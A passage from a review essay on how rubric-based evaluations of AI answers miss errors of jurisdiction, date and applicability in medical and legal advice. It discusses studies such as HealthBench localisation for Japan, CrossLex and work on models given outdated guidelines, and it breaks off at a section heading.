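| Generic | 0.583 / 0.397 | 0.649 / 0.500 | 0.794 / 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 / 0.513 | 0.658 / 0.582 | 0.669 / 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 / 0.736 | 0.817 / 0.767 | 0.826 / 0.792 |

Results under the generic rubric depended heavily on the grader. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B scored the false answer higher more often than the correct one, and Llama3-70B did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 had enough knowledge to do fairly well overall. It did better with the generic rubric than with OpenRubrics, so writing criteria for each question helps little if the criteria are still vague. The three graders' results were much more similar with RubricHub, whose criteria include specific facts.

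A generic criterion may therefore work worst for the law of small or unusual jurisdictions. In the tests on US state law described earlier, models were least accurate on rules that only a few states follow. A grader with the same weakness would struggle to notice that an answer had applied the majority rule in a state that doesn't follow it. None of the studies discussed here tested this directly.

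To find out which RubricHub criteria distinguished correct answers from false ones, Farrow and colleagues had a model sort all 5,633 criteria for the hardest pairs. It classed 79% as checks of a specific fact. Only 8.4% of these were met by both the correct and the false answer, compared with 31.5% of the other criteria, such as those about structure or coverage of a topic. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria and rescored the pairs with GPT-4.1's verdicts, paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The share of pairs in which the false answer scored higher did not change significantly, so AUROC fell mostly because the rubric gave more pairs equal scores.

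These conditions favoured the rubric because RubricHub had received most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A much simpler program that only measured whether that text supported each answer did about as well. An expert writing criteria for an ordinary patient's question rarely has such a close guide to the facts an answer might get wrong.

### Thirteen kinds of error in medical answers

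Farrow and colleagues used three benchmarks in their main experiment, each with its own rubrics. These were HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which draws on clinical cases posted online. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Two other models identified which kinds of error could plausibly occur in each answer, and another model inserted one error and left the rest of the text unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and then another model checked that the intended error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. If an edit failed, the model that inserted it tried once more, and the researchers discarded the edit if the second attempt also failed. The grader scored both versions separately on the same rubric and was not told that one contained an inserted error.

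The 13 kinds of error fall into five groups:

| Group | Errors | HealthBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Wrong dose, wrong threshold, wrong treatment, fabricated evidence | 1,043 |
| Contextual | Missed contraindication, wrong diagnosis, unsupported additional diagnosis | 204 |
| Urgency | Too little urgency, too much urgency | 158 |
| Omission | Missing step or safeguard, failure to seek information | 232 |
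| Calibration | Overconfidence, overgeneralisation | 284 |

The study bears only partly on applicability, because most of its errors are factual ones, such as an invented trial, that would be wrong for any patient. None of the 13 categories covers an answer that follows another country's rules or an old guideline. The closest match is the missed contraindication, in which a treatment that suits other patients could harm this one, but it accounts for only 44 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs. The experiment still tests whether a rubric's score falls when one important statement in a good answer becomes wrong. Graders would use the same criteria to judge an answer with an applicability error, which may be harder to spot because the statement is true in other cases.

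### Do the errors matter to clinicians?

A tied score would mean little if the edits were trivial, so five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, nine for each kind of error. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the altered passage highlighted, and judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

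In one pair, the original answer suggested paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection, and the altered one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers said the switch could change the child's care, and one cited Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness linked to aspirin in children. The same suggestion might have been fine for an adult, so this is an error of applicability in the strict sense.

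The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four kinds of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and excessive urgency. Without these, agreement rose to 84%. One disputed edit attached an invented registry study to a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the edit would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought false evidence might persuade the patient to consent.

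Fabricated evidence was the most common error on HealthBench, with 436 pairs, but reviewers rated it as able to change care only half the time. A tie on some of those pairs is therefore less alarming than a tie on a wrong dose, which every reviewer thought could change care.

### Ties were the most common result

The next table gives the share of pairs with each outcome.

| Benchmark | Original scores higher | Tie | Altered answer scores higher | Paired AUROC |
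|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On HealthBench, the paired AUROC is the 31.1% of pairs that the rubric ranked correctly plus half of the 57.7% that it tied. On HealthBench Professional, the paired AUROC was barely above chance. Its questions have about two criteria each, versus more than eleven on HealthBench, so they are less likely to include one about the altered statement.

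The ties suggest that the AUROC was near 0.5 because the criteria did not depend on the statement that had changed, not because the grader was guessing. In most HealthBench pairs, the grader returned the same verdict on every criterion for both answers. When the two scores differed, the original answer scored higher about 74% of the time. The Berlin rubric has the same problem, since the German and Californian rules satisfy the same four lines.

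Changing the grader helped only a little. On a second set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, with errors inserted by a different model, GPT-4.1 reached a paired AUROC of 0.608, GLM 5.2 reached 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.656. A tie was the most common result for all three. The kind of model that inserted the errors made almost no difference. The source of the original answers mattered more. Rubrics detected errors more often in the shorter answers of a weaker medical model, with a paired AUROC of 0.664, and the shorter length explained only part of that gap.

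The average also combines very different results for different kinds of error. On HealthBench, the original answer outscored the one with the error most of the time for only three of the 13 kinds: insufficient urgency (which had the highest paired AUROC, 0.846), wrong treatment and missed contraindications. These three tend to contradict the main recommendation, which an expert is likely to have put in the rubric. The AUROC was only 0.518 for wrong thresholds and 0.541 for wrong doses, neither clearly better than chance, although the clinicians had all agreed that both could change a patient's care. A rubric writer cannot write a criterion for every number in an answer.

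Results for additional diagnoses and fabricated evidence were also close to chance, at 0.524 and 0.516. Both usually add to the required content without removing it, so the answer still meets its positive criteria. The same happens when a legal answer gives the German rule and then adds the Californian one.

### Why a question-specific criterion may not be enough

Farrow and colleagues also compared question-specific criteria with generic ones on HealthBench. The paired AUROC was 0.61 for question-specific criteria and 0.54 for generic ones, a small gap in the expected direction. A question-specific criterion helps only if it includes the fact the error changes, and adding criteria about other matters brought no improvement. "States that contracts with minors may not be binding" is question-specific in the sense that an expert could have written it for the Berlin family alone, but an answer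 that gives the Californian rule would still meet it.

The checklists that DeLucia and colleagues tested on MedExpert had a similar weakness. A model wrote criteria for each question, using the two most similar HealthBench questions as examples, and graders marked each criterion as met or not. The scores distinguished complete from incomplete answers no better than chance (0.50 or 0.51) and slightly worse than the best result from a single five-point scale. The model could learn from the HealthBench examples what a criterion looks like, but not what clinicians would consider essential for a different patient.

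## Answers and rubrics that assume the wrong jurisdiction

In the Berlin example, the conversation showed where the family lived. Many questions leave this out because people rarely think to name their country. The model then has to ask, cover several countries or assume one. The criteria can also assume the wrong country, when experts write them with one health or legal system in mind and a developer uses them for people who live under another.

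### The country a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a question names no country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in matching English and Chinese versions, and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Seven models answered each prompt in both languages three times: once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to answer directly and concisely, and once with an instruction to give only one answer, their "single best response". This produced 2,520 responses.

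A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response followed, without seeing which model had written it. A response about the US tax agency and federal tax brackets counted as American. One that compared several countries or kept to general principles counted as belonging to no single country. A second annotator labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them (a kappa of 0.78).

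Wang and Suresh report the four American and three Chinese models separately. Combining their figures gives these shares:

| Instruction | English: US rules | English: no single country | Chinese: Chinese rules | Chinese: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Answer directly and concisely | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

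The paper's headline figures, 74.5% and 53.3%, come from the last row. In English, the models usually compared countries or stayed general unless the instruction forced them to choose, which tripled the share of US answers. People who write in English therefore meet the problem mostly when the system pushes the model to choose a country. In Chinese, about half of the responses used Chinese rules under every instruction, so the problem also arises in ordinary use.

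Which country's rules a model used depended much more on the language of the question than on where its developer was based. When told to give one answer to an English question, the three Chinese models used US rules 81% of the time and Chinese rules less than 1% of the time. Under the same instruction, the four American models answering in Chinese used Chinese rules 59% of the time and never used US rules. All seven models leaned the same way in all three conditions.

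The study can't identify the cause. Wang and Suresh suggest that English web text about taxes or trade unions mostly covers American ones, and that feedback from US-based annotators strengthens the tendency to assume US rules. Hidden instructions from the providers and small differences in wording between the English and Chinese versions could also contribute. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so mainland rules are a fairly reasonable guess. US rules are a weaker guess for English, which people in dozens of countries use to deal with their own governments. Both guesses would give a Chinese speaker in Munich the wrong country's rules.

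No real person asked these questions, so the percentages measure the models' assumptions, not their errors. Real questions are longer and often contain a clue to the country. Five of the seven models are also small or inexpensive. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its English responses, compared with 43% to 54% for the other American models, so stronger models may well be more careful. But Wang and Suresh cite a business magazine's report of real cases, in which Canadian accountants were correcting AI tax guidance that applied US rules to their clients.

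Like Taranukhin and Shwartz, they recommend that the model ask for the location or state the scope of its answer. Asking burdens users, particularly newcomers to a country who may not know the official terms, so a short note on scope is sometimes better.

*WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle information-seeking questions, includes a criterion called "US-Bias Absence" that checks whether an answer wrongly assumes US jurisdiction. If the question contains no explicit cue, such as a US state or a US tax form, the grader treats the jurisdiction as unknown. An answer then scores 0 if it presents US deposit insurance or at-will employment as though it applied everywhere, unless it prominently says that the information is specific to the US or prompts the user to verify local rules. The criterion would miss an answer in Chinese that assumes Chinese law without saying so, because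 the grader looks only for American signals.

### Matching conclusions to three legal systems

Once a question names the country, the model no longer has to guess, but it still has to keep one country's rules apart from another's. CrossLex, the source of the membership example, tests this across its three legal systems. Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law and wrote seven versions of the facts for each, which makes 385 fact groups. From these they built 6,149 questions of three types:

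- In the single-jurisdiction task, the question names one legal system, and the model picks the right conclusion under it.
- In the joint task, every option lists a conclusion for China, one for California and one for Germany. The model picks the option in which all three are right.
- In the matching task, the model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction. The answer counts as correct only if all three assignments are right.

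In the single-jurisdiction task, the model might have to say what happens to the membership contract under German law. In the matching task, it would have to sort conclusions such as "the minor may cancel" and "the representative must approve", along with some wrong ones.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
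| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right legal conclusions but often fail to match them to the right legal system. The drop in the last column fits this. But the joint task also involves all three legal systems, and every model in the table scored at least 97% on it, so some of the drop must come from how the question is posed in the matching task.

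Scores fall on the matching task partly because it gives a model three chances to make a mistake. On single-jurisdiction questions, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 98.7% of the time for China and for California, and 97.4% for Germany. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right about 95% of the time, which accounts for part of its fall to 86.9%. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 gives about 99%, so the extra chances for error explain almost none of its fall to 43.7%.

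The joint task may also be easier because a model can work by elimination. A model that handles German law well can discard every option that misstates it, even if it handles Chinese law less well. A pool of separate conclusions allows less elimination. The matching questions also rely more on facts that Yang and colleagues chose to produce different outcomes in the three places.

GPT-5.6's mistakes have a pattern that confusion between laws does not explain well. A model that swaps the Chinese and German rules still gets California right. Llama 3.3 70B seems to make mistakes of this sort, since it was right about California 77.8% of the time and about Germany 66.0% of the time but rarely had all three right together. GPT-5.6 was right about China, California and Germany 47.6%, 46.6% and 50.7% of the time, barely more often than it was right about all three at once. If those percentages cover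 the same questions, it must have got all three wrong on at least 42% of them:

$$100 - 43.7 - (3.9 + 2.9 + 7.0) = 42.5$$

The numbers in brackets are the amounts by which each jurisdiction's score exceeds 43.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same pattern. Getting everything right or everything wrong suggests a misread instruction, or an answer format the scoring program could not handle, more than confusion between two countries. The models' citation scores also fit this explanation. GPT-5.6's score for citing the right authorities fell from 39.3 on the joint task to 18.7 on the matching task, although both tasks cover the same three legal systems. Claude's score hardly changed (52.1 and 51.5).

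Yang and colleagues kept a question in the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer with matching citations, and legal reviewers then checked it. Requiring agreement removes questions that divide strong models, so the near-perfect scores in the first two columns probably overstate what models know. It also makes the result even stranger, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answers to the matching questions that their immediate successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly failed.

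The 43.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.6 would give a family the wrong country's law. Claude's 86.9% is easier to trust, and it suggests that even a model that knows each rule separately sometimes assigns one to the wrong country. A better test would have models write free-text answers to the same facts and have lawyers check which country's rule each answer gave.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested written answers from three older models, from late 2024. They turned posts from an online legal-advice forum into 100 short problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and asked the models to cite and summarise a relevant law. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the laws and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates for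 major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

The models almost always cited a law that exists. Their usual error was to give the wrong section number or misstate what the section provides, so the study does not show models applying American rules in Sydney. But naming the place did not make the answers equally good everywhere. Answers that cited Australia's national employment act contained an error 39% of the time, while all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained one. Curran and colleagues suspect that laws covering fewer people appear less often in the training data. Newer models probably make all of these errors less often.

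### Criteria from another country's health system

A benchmark's criteria can still reflect their original jurisdiction after its conversations are translated. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) examined how well HealthBench suits Japan. They translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and graded the Japanese answers against the original English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in OpenAI's English results. Its score on global health conversations fell from 0.398 to 0.338, the largest drop among the seven themes. Criteria that don't fit Japan could explain some of this, but so could weaker answers in Japanese, a grader that read the criteria too literally, or chance, since they ran the test only once.

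To look for the misfits directly, Hisada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the conversations and their rubrics by whether they would work in Japan:

| Gemini's verdict | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they stand | 82.1% | 39.1% |
| Usable after adjustment | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Unsuitable | 2.7% | 3.8% |

They summarise this as 17% of scenarios and over 60% of criteria that need localisation or do not fit. The second figure is probably a share of rubrics, not criteria. The counts behind the right-hand column add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so Gemini seems to have given each conversation's whole rubric one label. A single foreign telephone number among ten criteria would then be enough to mark the rubric as needing adjustment.

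This makes a large difference. A HealthBench rubric has 9.7 criteria on average. If only 9% of all criteria were unsuitable and they were scattered at random, the share of rubrics with at least one of them would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{9.7} \approx 0.60$$

Criteria that don't fit the case probably cluster in certain rubrics. That would make their true share of all criteria higher than 9%, though it could still be far below 60%.

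Gemini also applied the label broadly. In one conversation, a health professional asks about a lung infection in a patient with cystic fibrosis, and the rubric requires treatment with several drugs to prevent resistance. Gemini marked the case as needing adjustment because cystic fibrosis is very rare in Japan, but nothing in its explanation suggests that Japanese doctors would treat the disease differently. No medical expert checked the labels.

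Other, more convincing examples would not help a patient in Japan. Some criteria require a US or Russian crisis line for a person with suicidal thoughts, and some conversations are about billing Medicare, the US public insurance scheme.

Hisada and colleagues also print an answer that lost points. A person with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The criterion required advice to eat more protein to feel full, with examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader marked it as not met, partly because the answer didn't mention these foods. The answer also didn't say that more protein would help the person feel full, so it might have failed even if the criterion had listed Japanese foods.

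### The same answers under two rubrics

A later study from the same research group, *JHealthBench-L*, measured how much difference the criteria make. It covers 79 HealthBench conversations with patients and other laypeople. Each conversation has two Japanese rubrics, a machine translation of the original and a localised version that a model drafted and Japanese doctors revised. Eighteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, answered each conversation three times.

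In 44 of the 79 cases, the conversation needed no changes, so the researchers could grade the same answers under both rubrics. Some of the differences in grades have nothing to do with the criteria, because a grader does not always give the same verdict twice. To measure this noise, the researchers used the 183 criteria whose text and weight were the same in both versions.

| Criteria | Verdicts that changed |
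|---|---|
| Same text and weight | 7.3% |
| All with modified text | 17.7% |
| Translated afresh with the same meaning | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japan | 25.5% |

The modified criteria changed verdicts about ten percentage points more often than noise alone would, and those adapted to Japan did so about eighteen points more often. Small changes of wording had much less effect. The overall figure of 17.7% reflects the doctors' repairs to faults in the original criteria, such as a penalty for good first-aid instructions, as well as localisation.

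The doctors' revisions also allow a rough check on the 60% figure. Two models compared the two rubrics and sorted the changes by purpose. They agreed every time that 335 of the 1,022 criteria in the localised version, about a third, had changed to suit Japan. The share in the full benchmark may be lower, because the 79 cases are not a random sample of HealthBench. A model had judged only 30 of the 300 candidates usable without changes.

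### A chest-pain case

One of the 44 unchanged conversations is about sudden chest pain. The original was in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gives nine points for telling the user to call one of Brazil's emergency numbers (191, 192 or 193). The translation kept those numbers, while the localised rubric gives the nine points for 119, Japan's ambulance number.

One of Claude Opus 5.5's answers told the user not to drive, to call 119, and to use #7119, a Japanese line for advice on urgent symptoms. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the localised one. Of the 25 criteria, 21 had the same verdict in both versions, so the whole difference of 0.33 came from the other four. Under the translated rubric, the answer was penalised for the emergency number and for not telling the user to take aspirin.

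The other models had the same problem. None of the 54 answers (three from each of 18 models) met the emergency-call criterion under the translated rubric, while 48 met it under the localised one. The remaining six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number.

*JHealthBench-L* uses this case as an illustration because several verdicts changed for one easily explained reason. Most cases changed far less. Across the 44 unchanged conversations, the average score rose by only 0.018 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.044).

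The localised criterion also rests on a guess about the country, because the conversation needed no editing for Japan and so presumably names no country. Inferring Japan from Japanese is much safer than inferring the United States from English, but a Japanese speaker in São Paulo should call 192. The six answers that said only to call an ambulance would have been correct in both places, yet they lost nine points. A number is useful enough in an emergency to deserve credit. When a question states no country, the criterion could give the points for an instruction to call the local emergency service, with 119 as the number in Japan.

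### Correct advice penalised and foreign advice rewarded

A rubric based on Californian law penalised the correct answer for the Berlin family and rewarded the wrong one. The Brazilian criteria can do the same when the patient lives in Japan:

| Criterion from the Brazilian rubric | Answer written for Japan | Answer written for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call 191, 192 or 193 (+9) | Misses nine points | Earns nine points |
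| Does not advise taking aspirin (negative) | Loses points | Avoids the penalty |

The evidence for the middle column is much better. All 54 chest-pain answers missed the nine points. Across the 44 unchanged conversations, localisation reduced undeserved penalties. For the negative criteria that the doctors had adapted to Japan, the share of answers penalised fell by 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.7).

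Neither Japanese study measured how often a rubric rewards advice meant for another country. The 17.7% figure counts verdicts that changed in either direction, so it may include some foreign advice that lost credit, but it doesn't distinguish this from local advice that gained credit. In the chest-pain case, no answer gave a Brazilian number, so none wrongly received the points.

Hisada and colleagues identify a criterion that could reward bad advice. In their example, a person with scalp psoriasis can't afford to return to the clinic, and the rubric gives credit for explaining that clobetasol, a very strong steroid, can be used for up to ten nights without supervision. The drug requires a prescription in Japan, but it also does in the United States, so the criterion may have been questionable before anyone translated it. The example doesn't include a model's answer, so it shows only what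 the rubric would reward.

The models in these studies answered in Japanese and, at least in the chest-pain case, gave advice suited to Japan. Wang and Suresh found the same tendency in Chinese. An answer that suits the language of the question loses points under a translated rubric because it conflicts with the criteria.

English may produce the opposite error. If a person in Sydney asks about unpaid wages without naming the country, the model and the expert who wrote the rubric may both assume US law, and the wrong answer then scores well. Comparing a translated rubric with a localised one would not reveal this error, because nothing was translated. None of these studies measured how common it is, but the conditions for it exist. Models often choose US rules for English questions, and many of the medical tasks with an identifiable country are American.

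### Why a stable ranking does not show that a rubric is valid

The two Japanese rubrics ranked the 18 models in a similar order. *JHealthBench-L* measures the similarity with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Eighteen models make 153 pairs. If 139 pairs keep their order and 14 reverse it, then

$$\tau = \frac{139 - 14}{153} = 0.817$$

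which is the reported value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came first and second under both rubrics, and the bottom three models also kept their places. The average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451. A developer who looked at nothing else might decide that translation was good enough.

But a criterion can be wrong without changing the ranking. The criterion about the Brazilian emergency number lowered the score of every answer from every model by nine points, so it could not change the models' order. If a rubric contained only errors like this, tau would be exactly 1, and every score would be too low. Errors can also cancel within a case, when an answer loses points under one misplaced criterion and gains some under another.

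The two rubrics also share nearly half of their content. Of the 1,022 localised criteria, 240 have the same text as in the translation and another 231 differ only in wording. This overlap alone produces some agreement between the rankings. Comparing the rankings can't expose mistakes in the shared criteria, because those mistakes affect both equally. A rubric is valid if its verdicts are right for the person who asked, and checking this requires someone who knows the local rules to read the criteria.

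Even where the order held, the distances between models changed. All five commercial models gained from localisation, by 0.045 to 0.078, while several open models gained nothing or lost a little:

| Model | Translated rubric | Localised rubric | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 2nd in both |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.497 | 0.574 | 4th, then 3rd |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 0.517 | 0.510 | 3rd, then 4th |
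| gpt-oss-120b | 0.470 | 0.485 | 5th, then 8th |

After localisation, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, roughly doubled from 0.065 to 0.128. Weblab-MedLLM, a version of gpt-oss-120b further trained on Japanese medical text, ranked above GPT-6.1-Sol under the translated rubric and below it under the localised one. The commercial models seem to have given correct Japanese details that could not earn credit under the translated criteria. On the criteria adapted to Japan, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose by 0.15 after localisation, while gpt-oss-120b's rose by 0.01. These scores include the 35 cases in which the conversation also changed, so the models' answers differed between the two versions too.

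A translated rubric may be good enough for choosing between models that differ widely in quality, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model is ready for Japanese patients. Someone relying on the translated rubric for the chest-pain question would conclude that none of the 18 models can tell a patient whom to call, even though nearly all of their answers gave the right number.

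## Superseded law and outdated guidelines

The Berlin family needs the version of German law that governs its contract. A rule from the right country can still be too old or too new for the case. Rubric criteria can also become outdated, because a developer may keep using them for years after an expert writes them.

### Four dates

Suppose that a buyer in India signed a contract for a plot of land in 2016, and the seller refused to hand the land over in 2020. In 2026 the buyer asks an AI model whether a court would force the sale through. A developer scores the answer with a rubric from 2023. Four dates matter here:

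| Date | In this case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Source issued | 2018, when India amended the relevant act | Whether the source could cover the events at all |
| Events | 2016 (contract) and 2020 (refusal) | Which version of the law governs |
| Question asked | 2026 | Which later rulings the answer should take into account |
| Rubric written | 2023 | Which later rulings the criteria leave out |

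Even the date of a source can be ambiguous. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* distinguishes between the day a rule enters into force, the day it starts to apply, and the day an official database records it. A statute with a waiting period starts to apply only when that period ends, and a retroactive statute applies to events that happened before it existed.

The purpose of the question often determines which date matters most. A patient seeking treatment needs the current guideline, but a lawyer asking whether a doctor acted properly in 2018 needs the one in force then. In a contract dispute, the date of the contract may determine which law applies. A criterion that rewards "the current rule" would work for the patient's question but would credit an answer that misleads the lawyer.

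### A newer statute that may not apply

The land buyer wants specific performance, a court order that makes the seller carry out the contract instead of paying compensation. Indian courts used to grant it at their discretion. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 made it the normal remedy, with exceptions.

In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the amendment was strictly prospective, so it did not apply to contracts made earlier (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*). Under that ruling, the old discretionary rule still governed the buyer's 2016 contract, even though the seller broke it two years after the new rule came in. The court recalled the judgment in late 2024, and John and colleagues regard the question as unsettled since then.

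In 2023, the newest statute did not apply to this buyer, so a criterion such as "Applies the 2018 amendment" would have rewarded a mistake. A good criterion that year would have been "States that the amendment does not cover earlier contracts." By 2026, the same criterion gives points to an answer that presents as settled law a judgment that has since been recalled, and withholds them from an answer that accurately explains the uncertainty.

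John and colleagues tested three consumer systems on 60 short contract cases in early 2026. Of the ten cases on the amendment and related developments, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In the case about earlier contracts, Meta AI treated the matter as settled, missed the recall and rated its own confidence at 10 out of 10. In another case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for a seller to put things right. The amended act requires 30 days' written notice, and no earlier version of the rule explains the error.

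The paper suggests that decades of older judgments may outweigh the few recent texts in a model's training data. The results fit this idea but are weak evidence for it. Every system did worst on the amendment cases, but only by one case out of ten compared with its next-worst category. The prompt also told the models to answer as a Supreme Court judge with a "definitive verdict", which may have discouraged them from calling a question open. Even the paper's discussion refers to the amendment's "prospective nature", although its methods section says it is uncertain whether the amendment is prospective.

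### What models remember of changed guidelines

Medicine has larger studies, because guidelines come in dated editions that researchers can compare. In one recent change, the manufacturer of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan withdrew its US indication for advanced bladder cancer in 2024, and the European Association of Urology removed the drug from its 2025 guideline. Doctors still use it for breast cancer, so a model has to drop the bladder cancer recommendation while keeping most of what it has learned about the drug. Much of the older text about bladder cancer still supports that recommendation.

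Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested many changes of this kind in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They started with about 23,000 open-access articles that looked like guidelines, and used a language model to link successive editions by the same organisation on the same topic. This gave 721 differences between a newer and an older edition, and they turned each into a multiple-choice question. The options were the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

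GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each chose the newer recommendation about 71% of the time and the older one 17% and 15% of the time, respectively. Small models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the older recommendation in a quarter of its answers.

Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because established guidelines appear in many later articles, while new ones have had little time to spread. If so, developers can't assume that a model's training covered a guideline well just because it was published before the cutoff.

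When a question asked for the recommendation in an earlier edition and gave its year, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the newer edition. A model that scored 70% on newer guidance would score between about 18% and 38% on older guidance. A lawyer asking about treatment in 2018 would therefore get less reliable answers than a patient asking about treatment now. Search tools did not reliably solve the problem, with effects ranging from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

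"Newer" is relative in this test, because the newest edition in a series could date from any year between 2008 and 2026. Editions outside the open-access collection have probably superseded some of these. GPT-5 was also more than a year behind the best models by late 2026.

### Models with the new edition in front of them

An obvious remedy is to give the model the revised guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, examined how well this works. They collected 1,709 revisions to individual recommendations and gave models either the earlier recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, the earlier recommendation alone, or no guideline text.

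The main results come from the first condition, in which the model had everything it needed. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and fully incorporated the revised guidance. These are the results for three of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
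| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Full incorporation is a strict standard, and some answers missed it only because of minor omissions. Others left out a condition that decides which patients qualify, or kept part of the old advice. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a sample enriched for validation and found 144 with incomplete incorporation, of which 61 were clinically incorrect.

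Qwen3-4B retained the old advice outright less often, in 5.9% of its answers overall and 10.7% when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Prompting the model to prioritise the revised evidence cut the overall share to 4.3%, but the share of answers that fully incorporated the revision barely changed.

The three columns also show how much a score can depend on the wording of a criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol would get credit for 98% of its answers under the criterion "Recognises that the guideline has changed", but for 78% of the same answers under a criterion that required the new recommendation with all its conditions.

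In the most recent evaluation, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) covered both date and region. They used BMJ Best Practice, a continually updated clinical reference work with US and International editions. They compared US topics from December 2025 with the same topics in September 2026 and wrote 630 patient scenarios in which the revision made a difference. Another 731 scenarios depended on a difference between the US and International editions.

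Seven Gemini models wrote management plans, and Gemini also graded them on a four-point scale. The figures below are the average share of plans that received the top grade. Some are calculated from the average gains that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model received | Newly revised US guidance | International guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient scenario only | 70.9% | 58.1% |
| Web search results | 75.5% | 62.3% |
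| The right edition | 85.9% | 77.0% |
| The superseded or US edition | Lower than with no guidance | Lower than with no guidance |

All seven models did worse when given an old edition than when given none. This is a problem for any system that retrieves documents without checking their dates, because the model tends to follow the documents it receives. Web search helped only a little, which Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute partly to search results that missed recent revisions or included older and American sources.

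On the International cases, some plans used local terms, such as the British emergency number 999, but applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. A criterion that checked only for the right emergency number would give such a plan full credit.

The scenarios target differences between editions, so the models would probably do better with ordinary patients. Google made the models, the scenarios and the grader. The grader matched physicians' ratings on 178 of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned its prompt on ratings of those same 200 scenarios, so this agreement may be somewhat inflated.

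Of the 354 US topics in the evaluation's collection, 140 had a substantive clinical change within about nine months. A single altered threshold counts as a change, and most of the advice in those topics presumably stayed the same. Still, a rubric writer who never rechecked the source would have missed a change in roughly two out of five topics.

### Repealed law and misleading sources

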